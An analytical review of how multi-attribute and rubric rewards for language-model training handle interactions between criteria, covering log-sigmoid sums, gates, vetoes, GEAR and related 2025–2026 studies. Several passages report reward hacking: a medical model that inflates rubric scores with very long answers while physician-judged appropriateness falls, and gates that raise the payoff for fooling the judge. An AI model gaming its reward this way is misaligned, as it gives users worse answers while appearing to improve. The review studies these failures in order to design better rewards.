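Wang, Nagpal and colleagues start from the goal that a trained policy should give the answers that the starting model would give, conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each answer's original probability by its chance of being good. They also allow a stronger or weaker version of this goal, which raises that chance to the power 1/γ:

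π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · P(good)^(1/γ).

This matches the earlier formula for the ideal policy if u = log P(good).

In one approach, an answer is good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. The answer's margin, m, is its reward minus the reference's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the answer is good is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), where σ is the sigmoid function. The reward used for training is log σ(m).

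When an answer should have several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward should be the logarithm of the probability that it has all of them. Separate reward models for each property don't determine this probability. Suppose half of people would judge an answer helpful and half would judge it harmless. The chance that a person judges it both is 50% if these are the same people and 0% if they are opposite halves.

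Wang, Nagpal and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements on different properties are independent. The chance in this example is then 25%. The assumption allows helpful answers to be more harmful on average, because it only concerns judgements of the same answer. But it would fail if some evaluators were stricter than others about everything. Given independence, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

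u = log σ(m₁) + log σ(m₂) + … + log σ(mₙ).

Consider one answer with margins of 4 and −2, and another with margins of 1 and 1.

| Margins | Plain sum | log σ(m₁) | log σ(m₂) | Log-sigmoid reward | Chance that both are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 2 | −0.02 | −2.13 | −2.15 | 12% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.63 | 53% |

The plain sum gives both answers the same reward, so training on it leaves their relative odds unchanged. Training on the log-sigmoid rule with γ = 1 multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the other by about 4.6.

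Adding up log σ(m) across attributes limits how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, because no term can rise above 0. If one margin is −1, its term is −1.31, and the total stays below that however much the other margin improves. Well below the reference, however, log σ(m) is almost equal to m, so the rule behaves like a plain sum. Margins of −10 and −2 give −12.1, while −6 and −6 give −12.0. The rule therefore does not automatically reject a response for one very bad score, and its effect depends heavily on where the developer sets the reference.

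### Where the complementarity comes from

The goal is for every property to be good, but the log-sigmoid reward sums one term per property, so its interactions are all zero. Complementarity appears only when the policy exponentiates the reward. The table shows this for two properties with γ = 1, where each margin is either −2 or 4.

| | Both −2 | One −2, one 4 | Both 4 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
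| Reward | −4.254 | −2.145 | −0.036 | 0 |
| e^reward (factor applied to the answer's probability) | 0.014 | 0.117 | 0.964 | +0.74 |

Raising one margin from −2 to 4 increases the factor by 0.10 if the other margin is low and by 0.85 if it is high. The effect of one margin also depends on the other under a plain sum of rewards, because e^(m₁ + m₂) is the product of e^m₁ and e^m₂. Unlike the plain sum, the log-sigmoid rule prevents either property from contributing a factor above 1.

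This kind of complementarity doesn't strengthen the association between good properties, because raising one margin multiplies the factor by 8.2 whatever the other margin is. If the starting model gives the four combinations of high and low margins equally often, then after ideal training 89% of answers have the high margin on any one property and 80% have it on both. That is about what we would expect if the properties were independent (0.89 × 0.89).

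We can state this more generally using the odds ratio, which measures how strongly two properties go together:

(share with both × share with neither) / (share with only the first × share with only the second).

If the reward depends only on which of the two properties an answer has, an additive reward keeps this ratio the same as in the starting model, and an interaction of I multiplies it by e^(I/γ). In the running example, correctness and clarity have an interaction of +3, so the ratio would rise by a factor of about 20 when γ is 1.

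The derivation also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, but in practice the choice may be between imperfect policies. Suppose that half of one model's answers have margins of 4 on both properties, and the other half have margins of −2 on both. A second model's answers all have a margin of 4 on one property and −2 on the other, with each property high half the time. Both models have an average log-sigmoid reward of −2.145, but the first model's answers have an average chance of 49% of being good in both respects, compared with 12% for the second model's. The probability itself, unlike its logarithm, has a positive interaction, so a developer who wanted to favour the first model could use it as the reward.

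Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the rule on conversations that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small reward model for each property and used both to train a version of Google's PaLM 2. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the untransformed rewards. An answer counted as a win if a larger evaluator model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties.

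The log-sigmoid rule won more often than the weighted sum, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-k sampling with up to 191 answers. It also produced answers with more similar scores on the two properties. The best-of-k result is more informative because it depends only on how the rule ranks answers, not on the size of the gaps between them. However, the test measures the same balanced success that the rule rewards, and the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The results are therefore good evidence that the rule produces balanced answers, but weaker evidence that people prefer them.

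The choice of reference mattered. In a test on helpfulness alone, using a reference reward of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the reward untransformed. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so a reward of 0 might represent an excellent answer to one prompt and a terrible answer to another.

### A steeper penalty for low scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their rule from economics. The Inada conditions say that a little more of a good is enormously valuable to someone who has almost none and nearly worthless to someone who has plenty. With the settings that worked best, their transformation replaces a score r with

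- ln(r + 1) if r is above 0
- 2r if r is 0 or below.

The reward adds the harmlessness score, transformed in this way, to the untransformed helpfulness score. An answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness gets 4 − 4 = 0, while one that scores 1 for both gets 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The reward is again a sum of one term per attribute, so the attributes don't interact. This rule also limits compensation less than the log-sigmoid rule does, because the helpfulness term has no ceiling. If the first answer's helpfulness rises to 6, its reward becomes 2, which is higher than the second answer's, even though it is just as harmful as before.

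The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and the same kind of conversations as the log-sigmoid study. A larger Gemma model compared the transformed version's answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum of the two scores. The transformed version won about 34% of the harmlessness comparisons, lost about 11% and tied in 55%, so it won 75% of those that had a winner.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested each half of the transformation separately. The preference rates below count a tie as half a win, so 50% means no difference from the plain sum.

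| Change to the harmlessness score | Preference rate, harmlessness | Preference rate, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper penalty and diminishing returns | 61% | 52% |
| Steeper penalty only | 57% | 59% |
| Diminishing returns only | 57% | 27% |

The steeper penalty seems to account for most of the improvement. Used alone, it scored slightly higher on average across the two measures than the full transformation did. The only baseline was an equally weighted sum. Doubling the penalty for low harmlessness scores is similar to giving harmlessness more weight, so a sum with better weights might have done as well. The baseline was also easy to beat, and in one example it answered a question about how to check a surge protector by saying that it was not a doctor.

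### Multiplying two scores

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the reward √(UL), in which U and L interact. U measures the user's welfare, and L measures what the paper calls the model's welfare, which includes efficiency and following a required format. If each is either 0.25 (low) or 1 (high), the reward is 0.25 when both are low, 0.5 when only one is high and 1 when both are high. Raising both therefore adds 0.25 more than the sum of the gains from raising each alone, so the interaction is +0.25. The logarithm of this reward, ½ log U + ½ log L, is additive. Best-of-k sampling would choose the same answers under both versions, but KL-penalised training would produce different policies.

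Zhu and colleagues chose the formula from the CES family. They wanted a reward that treats U and L alike, rises whenever either improves, and is zero whenever either is zero. (The last two requirements conflict when U is zero, because an increase in L should then raise the reward but can't.)

The interaction they wanted is between U and L, but each of these is itself a weighted sum:

- U = 0.5 × answer quality + 0.2 × suitable length + 0.3 × short reasoning
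- L = 0.4 × answer quality + 0.2 × suitable length + 0.2 × correct format + 0.2 × payoff analysis

The payoff analysis is a table that the model writes before answering, which estimates how much different replies would benefit each side.

These inner sums let high scores on some components make up for much of what is lost on others. If every component runs from 0 to 1, an answer with no quality but full marks for everything else gets √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.55. One with perfect quality and zero for everything else gets √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45. Multiplying U by L protects against neglect of either as a whole, but not against neglect of quality.

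Components that appear only in L, such as format and payoff analysis, can also be substitutes. If U is 0.64 and the rest of L comes to 0.36, the reward is 0.48 with neither component, 0.60 with one and 0.70 with both, so the interaction is about −0.02. Short reasoning appears only in U, so it is a complement of both. This pattern is a side effect of how the formula groups the components, and it isn't obvious why a developer would want it.

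Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on four kinds of task and compared √(UL) with the average of U and L, and with U or L alone. The product raised √(UL) by an average of 7.2%, but we would expect that from training on it. The separate scores for answer quality are more informative:

| Task | Trained on √(UL) | Trained on the average | Better of U alone and L alone |
|---|---|---|---|
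| Mathematics | 0.498 | 0.419 | 0.455 |
| Writing | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.704 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| Safety | 0.980 | 0.609 | 0.947 |

The product did best on every task. It also beat the average on three further datasets that weren't used in training, though training on U alone did better on one of them. I would discount the large gap on safety, because in a separate analysis of the models' behaviour on the same dataset the gap was much smaller, with 97.3% accuracy for the product and 94.3% for the average.

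Three human annotators also gave the product-trained model an average satisfaction rating of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only on example answers. They didn't rate the average-trained model, so the comparison between multiplying and adding depends on automated judges.

### Do non-linear combinations predict preferences better?

A developer can learn a formula from data instead of choosing one. Decision trees work well for this because they can represent interactions directly. A tree that splits answers first by correctness and then by clarity can assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 6 to the four kinds of answer. Boosting sums many small trees. If the attributes are yes-or-no and each tree uses at most k splits in a row, the possible sums are exactly the k-additive utilities, so trees with one split each give an additive reward.

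We could test whether interactions improve predictions by giving the same attribute scores to three models: a weighted sum, a sum of one flexible curve per attribute, and boosted trees with several splits. If the curves predict better than the weighted sum, attributes have diminishing or increasing returns. If the trees then predict new preferences better than the curves, that would be evidence of interactions.

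The closest evidence comes from human reviewers. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) predicts the overall ratings in reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, from the same reviewers' scores on separate criteria. Its prediction formula can be penalized for departing from a weighted sum. The formula worked best on held-out reviews with no penalty, and worst when it had to be exactly linear. The effect of raising one score also depended substantially on the others, which suggests that the criteria interact, not just that each has a nonlinear effect of its own. Some of this could be due to the upper limit of the rating scale, which can make additive values look like substitutes.

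In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a linear utility predicted survey participants' preferences about heart transplants at least as accurately as methods based on language models, even though those methods could also use the participants' written explanations. This supports using a linear model in practice, but it doesn't show that the participants' values were additive, because a language model may predict badly for many reasons.

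Studies that combine scores from several automated judges also leave the question open. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that learned combinations of ten judges' scores outperformed fixed rules such as the average, which explained about 50% of the variance in the target ratings. Its linear regressions used only the average score or the best judge's score, so the learned combinations' advantage could have come from weighting each judge separately, without any interactions.

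In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined three existing reward models by feeding their hidden states into a new network. They trained the network on human votes from Chatbot Arena, then tested it on held-out votes and a separate dataset of human preferences.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out Arena votes | Accuracy on separate preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
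| Log-sigmoid sum of the three scores | 56.6% | 59.5% |
| Best single model, unchanged | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Best single model, with a new output network | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| Hidden states of all three, combined | 68.0% | 61.7% |

The log-sigmoid rule barely improved on the average here, but this isn't a fair test of its purpose because the three models mostly judge overall quality rather than separate properties. The full method did much better, though a single model with a new output network trained on the same votes achieves most of the gain on Arena votes. Combining the models adds another 1.2 points on Arena and 0.5 on the separate preferences. Interactions might explain some of this additional gain, but so might the extra information in three sets of hidden states.

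A flexible formula also can't make up for attributes missing from the list. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models given only scores on explicit criteria with models also given the full text. The 42 tasks included predicting which papers a conference accepts and which stories readers vote for. A language model combined the scores, so it could represent interactions between criteria. But the criteria captured only 61–85% of the predictable preference in fields such as creative writing and peer review, compared with at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law. Spangher and colleagues searched extensively for further criteria and estimated the value of any they had missed, so much of the remaining gap probably reflects qualities that are hard to put into words.

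## How do rubric rewards treat criteria that depend on one another?

Most rubric rewards ignore the dependence. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion in a checklist as met or unmet, and the reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met. An answer that fails the most important criterion can therefore make up the lost points by meeting easier ones. Several papers from 2026 change the formula so that failing a critical criterion also reduces the credit for others, which makes the criteria complements. The evidence so far favours mild versions of this change over strict ones. None of the changes can represent two desirable qualities as substitutes.

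### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the most common formula. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights).

Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights, and a total below 0 counts as 0. Apart from that limit, the rubric is a list of weighted goals with one attribute each, so every interaction is zero.

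Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for clearly advising urgent medical care and 2 points for each of five tips, such as offering fluids, for a total of 15. An answer with the urgent-care advice and one tip gets 7/15, or 0.47. An answer with all five tips but no urgent-care advice scores higher, at 10/15, or 0.67.

Giving the critical criterion more points helps only if some of the model's answers meet it. With 12 points for urgent care, the first answer would win by 0.64 to 0.45. But developers usually train on these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training reinforces the ones with above-average rewards. If the model rarely advises urgent care, most groups will contain no answer that does. Whatever the weight on urgent care, rewards in those groups will differ only because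 some answers give more tips than others, so the model learns to add tips.

### An experiment with medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions using the weighted sum. It then measured "coverage", the score on rubrics for individual questions, the same kind used in training. It also measured "appropriateness", the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded both.

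Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, adding a mention of a relevant item, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

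Length alone doesn't explain the decline. A version with half the length limit wrote answers 42% shorter but still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness. Changing the weights didn't help either (25.3). Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. But for science answers, one of these judges preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%, so this kind of check depends heavily on the judge.

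The weighted sum's effect on appropriateness varies by domain. Appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The paper doesn't establish why.

### Requiring criteria together

The same paper proposes a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, investigating further and deciding where the patient should go. If group k has a total weight of Wₖ, and gₖ is the product of the verdicts on its criteria, the reward is

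R = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the group's points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

Criteria in the same group are complements, but the groups' scores are still added together. In the fever example, suppose urgent care and the first tip form one group, worth 7 points, and the other four tips form another, worth 8. The answer with urgent care and the first tip gets 0.47, while the answer with only the five tips gets 0.53 and still scores higher. Putting all six criteria in one group would prevent this, but then both answers would get 0.

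The table gives the medical results, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

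Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But giving partial credit within a group worked as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and so did having a judge read the whole checklist and give a single score. The results therefore don't specifically favour requiring every criterion in a group to be met.

These results also don't show why grouping criteria helps. ProRubric's judge reads a description of the whole group and returns one verdict, so the product in the formula describes what the judge is told to do, and no separate verdicts are multiplied. In every version that beat the weighted sum, the judge considered several criteria at once, so the improvement may come from the judge marking down answers that were poor overall. This could be tested by having the judge mark each criterion separately and then multiplying the verdicts.

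Even ProRubric left the model's appropriateness well below its original level. Training the same model to imitate the dataset's example answers gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but worse results on medical exam questions (59.5% against 65.1%).

Grouping alone helped science answers less, recovering at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for full ProRubric. Science criteria often require a particular derivation, so a model can't satisfy them just by naming things. According to the paper, listing several such criteria together overburdens the judge, and rewriting them as one description makes them easier to mark.

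### Gates and vetoes

A gate withholds all credit until an answer meets the essential criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and gets a score from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 if

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

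Otherwise it is the weighted sum. A separate gate gives 0 to answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

If advising urgent care is essential in the fever example, the answer with five tips and no urgent-care advice gets 0, and the answer with urgent-care advice and one tip keeps its 0.47. This makes urgent-care advice a complement of every tip, but the tips don't interact with one another.

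The method applies this gate after rescaling scores within each group of answers, so an answer can fail because the others scored higher. Suppose the pass threshold is below 0.9, and one answer scores 0.9 on each of two essential criteria while every other answer in its group scores 1. Rescaling stretches the scores to run from 0.5 to 1, so both of the first answer's scores become 0.5 and it gets no reward. If all the answers had scored 0.9, they would all have passed.

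Yu and colleagues compared their method with training that only checks the final answer. With their method, the average score over 15 benchmarks was 77.7 instead of 76.4 on one set of training data, 78.1 instead of 76.4 on a second, and 78.2 instead of 77.4 on a third. The model scored 73.5 before either kind of training. The method also adds the rubric, the rescaling and a specially trained judge, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the gate contributed.

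A veto cancels credit when an answer makes a particular mistake, so it is the same as a gate whose essential criterion is avoiding that mistake. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use vetoes for "pitfalls", which are common errors such as describing an object that isn't in the image. Their reward combines a score for the final answer with a weighted sum over the rubric, and a confirmed pitfall cancels both. Adding the rubric raised the average score on a set of general and academic benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74. Linking each criterion's credit to the relevant part of the answer raised it to 68.04. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the veto.

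Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Focal Reward*. They trained three models with several aggregation rules, including one based on the lowest criterion score and a veto that they attribute to *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
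| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Both strict rules did worse than the plain sum for every model. One likely reason is that they ignore many improvements. With the lowest-score rule, for example, a better explanation doesn't raise the reward if another criterion still has the lowest score.

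But these benchmarks may also favor the weighted sum. One of them, HealthBench, adds up points for separate criteria, so a model can offset a critical failure there just as it can in training. HealthBench also supplied the coverage score in the medical experiment, where coverage rose while appropriateness fell sharply. The other five benchmarks don't specifically test for critical failures. A veto that prevented rare but serious mistakes might still lower the average.

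### Reducing credit instead of cancelling it

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a milder rule called GEAR. A language model first draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. For example, credit for using evidence might depend on the answer's facts being right. If criterion i depends on criterion j, its adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + λ(1 − qⱼ)),

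where pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i and qⱼ is the adjusted score of criterion j. If criterion j fails completely, criterion i keeps only a fraction λ of its credit. This fraction is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the second criterion only applies if the first one holds. A criterion with several prerequisites has one bracket for each, so failing two strong ones leaves 4% of the credit. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

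We can see the interaction by writing out the reward for two yes-or-no criteria, where the second depends on the first:

w₁s₁ + λw₂s₂ + (1 − λ)w₂s₁s₂.

The interaction is the coefficient on the product, (1 − λ)w₂. Setting λ to 1 gives the weighted sum, setting it to 0 gives a gate, and GEAR covers everything in between. If the second criterion describes a mistake, its weight is negative and so is the interaction. For example, a missing safety warning may matter only if the answer gives medical advice. If we instead define the criterion as including the warning, the interaction becomes positive, so the warning and the advice are complements.

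The table below shows how each rule treats the fever example. The last column gives the interaction between the urgent-care advice and the five tips as a group.

| Rule | Urgent care and first tip | Five tips only | Everything | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Two groups | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 | +0.47 |
| Strong prerequisite (λ = 0.2) | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1 | +0.53 |
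| Gate | 0.47 | 0 | 1 | +0.67 |
| One group | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

If every verdict is yes or no, weighted conjunctions can express all of these rules. For example, the gate can be written as one goal of "urgent care" worth 5 points and five goals of "urgent care and this tip" worth 2 points each. A Choquet integral gives different rewards from such a list only when the judge can give partial credit.

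GEAR did clearly better than both extremes. Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged the scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Human evaluators also preferred GEAR's answers to those from the weighted sum in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Which criteria are linked seems to matter. On the medical benchmark, GEAR scored 62.9 and the weighted sum scored 56.7, while a graph with the same number of links placed at random scored 55.8.

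A developer can get much of this benefit without a new formula. Lv and colleagues wrote each dependency into the wording of the dependent criterion, then added up the points as usual. Across the two models, this raised the average from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The judge then has to apply the interaction when scoring the criterion. ProRubric's judge also works from a description that combines several requirements.

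### Shifting the weights during training

Focal Reward, the method that did best in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum but changes the weights as training goes on. The judge scores every answer in a group on each criterion. The method then estimates how saturated each criterion is, from 0 to 1, by averaging its scores with more emphasis on the answers with the highest rewards. It multiplies the criterion's original weight by approximately

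(1 − saturation)²

and rescales the weights to keep their total the same. Suppose two criteria start with equal weights and have saturations of 0.9 and 0.4. The factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so the second criterion ends up with 97% of the total weight.

This weighting creates no interaction between criteria, because the weights are the same for every answer in a group. An extra point on a criterion adds the same amount to an answer's weighted score whatever its other scores are. High scores on easy criteria can still make up for a low score on a hard one, but they offset less of it once most of the group's best answers already meet the easy criteria.

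The improvement does seem to come from the changing weights. When Huang and colleagues froze them at their initial values, the average on four general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with equal weights (46.1). The method also improved results on hard criteria, as intended. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on criteria the untrained model did badly on was 47.4%, compared with 39.2% for fixed weights, while the rate on easy criteria was nearly the same. The trained model's answers were also about 20% shorter.

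These results suggest that some of the harm from weighted sums comes from continuing to reward what a model already does well, which is a different problem from a missing interaction. But Focal Reward can't help with a criterion that no answer in the group meets, because the answers all score the same on it whatever its weight. If the criterion is badly written and impossible to meet, it will also take weight away from the other criteria.

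### Redundant evidence and substitutes

Two criteria can overlap even when the things they describe aren't substitutes. Suppose a rubric has separate criteria for "says to call an ambulance" and "says to get emergency help". One sentence can meet both, and a weighted sum then counts the same advice twice, even though the second verdict is redundant evidence. By contrast, an answer with two worked examples contains two separate things, and the reader values the second one less.

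Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria purely as evidence. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which exam questions measure a student's hidden ability. Each answer has a hidden quality z, and the probability that it meets criterion j is

F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and F is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the prompt and the criterion's wording. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts, starting from a normal distribution centred on 0.

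This reward can contain interactions unrelated to anyone's values. The table shows the reward for two equally difficult criteria when aⱼ is 1 and the initial distribution has a variance of 1.

| Difficulty of both criteria | Meets neither | Meets one | Meets both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (b = 1) | −0.35 | 0.56 | 1.27 | −0.20 |
| Medium (b = 0) | −0.77 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Easy (b = −1) | −1.27 | −0.56 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

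Meeting one hard criterion is already good evidence of a high-quality answer, so meeting a second adds less, which makes hard criteria look like substitutes. Easy criteria look like complements because failing one is already strong evidence of low quality, and failing another adds little. Both patterns can appear even if a reader values the qualities behind the criteria additively.

The result also depends on the choice of F. With the logistic function, answers are ranked by a weighted sum with weights aⱼ, so difficulty can't affect the ranking. When Yazdani and colleagues set every aⱼ to 1, the logistic version tied all answers that met the same number of criteria. Using the normal distribution function instead separated 83% of the tied pairs of these answers on medical questions and 39% on science questions.

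Even this model doesn't remove the kind of redundancy in the ambulance example. It assumes that the verdicts on different criteria are independent given an answer's quality. Under the settings above, meeting a single hard criterion gives a reward of 0.88. Adding an exact copy of that criterion to the rubric raises the reward to 1.27, although the copy provides no new information.

Yazdani and colleagues tested the assumption and found that hidden quality explained 73–85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording. Among the most similarly worded pairs, the share still redundant after accounting for hidden quality was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the rate expected by chance. Among the least similar pairs, it was within 0.7 points of that rate.

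Substitute criteria and redundant criteria need different remedies. If a reader wants at least one of two worked examples, the reward should give full credit when either criterion is met. But if both criteria check for the same fact and the judge makes mistakes, this rule gives undeserved credit more often. Suppose that when an answer lacks the fact, the judge wrongly marks each criterion as met 10% of the time, independently. The answer then gets full credit 19% of the time, whereas averaging the two verdicts would keep its expected credit at 10%. To tell the two cases apart, we could find answers that meet only one of the criteria and ask people whether meeting the other too would improve them.

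Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with the hidden-quality reward than with the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence for better answers is weak. The clearer benefit is that the method needs less judging. It chose the most informative criteria to judge, used about half of them, and came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging.

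Choosing criteria this way may skip a safety criterion that nearly every answer meets, because its verdict is usually uninformative, even though a rare failure could matter more than everything else in the rubric. A single hidden quality also can't represent a trade-off, such as one between brevity and detail, because every criterion has to become more likely to be met as quality rises. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several hidden qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs.

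### What the repairs cost

A reward that requires an answer to meet every criterion can leave a model with nothing to learn from. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and each answer meets each one 70% of the time, independently. An answer then meets all ten only 2.8% of the time, so about 80% of groups of eight answers will contain no success. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If the criteria are split into two sets of five, and each set is rewarded separately when all five are met, only about 5% of groups will have identical rewards. In practice, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that when ProRubric put all the criteria in a single set, about two thirds of the groups of answers had identical rewards.

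Joint requirements also change which improvements increase the reward most. Suppose a group has five criteria, and the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. A weighted sum with equal weights increases the expected reward by 2% of the group's points, regardless of the other four. If the criteria are met independently, a joint requirement increases it by 6.6% when the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, but by less than 0.1% when it meets each of them 30% of the time. A joint requirement therefore discourages the model from collecting easy points in a group it will fail anyway, but it also gives little reward for early progress on a difficult group.

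Judge errors also do more damage when a single criterion can veto the reward. In a weighted sum, an answer wrongly marked down on one criterion loses only the points for that criterion. If three pitfalls can each veto the reward, and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, a faultless answer loses everything about 14% of the time. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right about 95.0% of individual criteria, but it marked every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of answers, even though their rubrics averaged about three criteria. Lv and colleagues suggest that such errors are why hard gating did worse than the weighted sum in their experiments.

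A gate also increases the reward for deceiving the judge about an essential criterion. In the fever example, if the judge wrongly credits an answer that has all five tips with urgent-care advice, the answer gains 0.33 under the weighted sum and the full 1 under the gate. To reduce such errors, Yu and colleagues have the judge extract the answer's claims without seeing the correct values, and a program then compares the claims with those values. On answers designed to fool it, the judge gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time with the program and 21.2% without it.

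Someone also has to decide which criteria depend on which. Two people checked 180 of GEAR's links and found 92% valid, but this check couldn't reveal dependencies missing from the graph. GEAR can remove credit that it should keep. In human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites the answer met, compared with 23% for hard gating. The fractions 0.6, 0.2 and 0 are fixed settings, not estimates of how much people value one quality without another.

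Finally, these structures can turn substitutes into complements. ProRubric has to put every criterion in exactly one group. If a rubric lists "gives a citation" and "gives a derivation" as separate criteria and ProRubric groups them together, an answer with only one gets no credit for that group, even if either would satisfy the reader. ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum on a research benchmark where breadth was the goal. GEAR doesn't cover alternatives either, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. With yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest solution is to write "gives a citation or a derivation" as one criterion.

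## What happens when a misstated interaction is optimised?

Optimisation can turn a small error in how a reward represents an interaction into a total loss of value. The reward may be nearly right for the answers a developer has seen, but training moves the policy towards high-reward answers, where the reward may be most wrong. The size of the loss depends less on whether two attributes are complements than on whether more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

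### A 2% error and a total loss

Suppose an answer's true utility is the square root of xy, where x and y are its scores for correctness and clarity, and the two scores can add up to at most 10. The best answer then scores 5 on each. A developer who has seen only answers close to this one might use the weighted sum 0.51x + 0.49y as the reward.

| Answer | True utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
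| (4,6) | 4.90 | 4.98 |
| (5,5) | 5 | 5 |
| (6,4) | 4.90 | 5.02 |
| (8,2) | 4 | 5.06 |
| (10,0) | 0 | 5.10 |

For the answers next to (5,5), the sum is wrong by only about 2%. But the sum rises slightly with each point moved from clarity to correctness, so maximising it leads to (10,0), which is worth nothing. As we saw earlier, weighted sums usually predict people's judgements well, but we only have evidence of this for the kinds of answers people judged.

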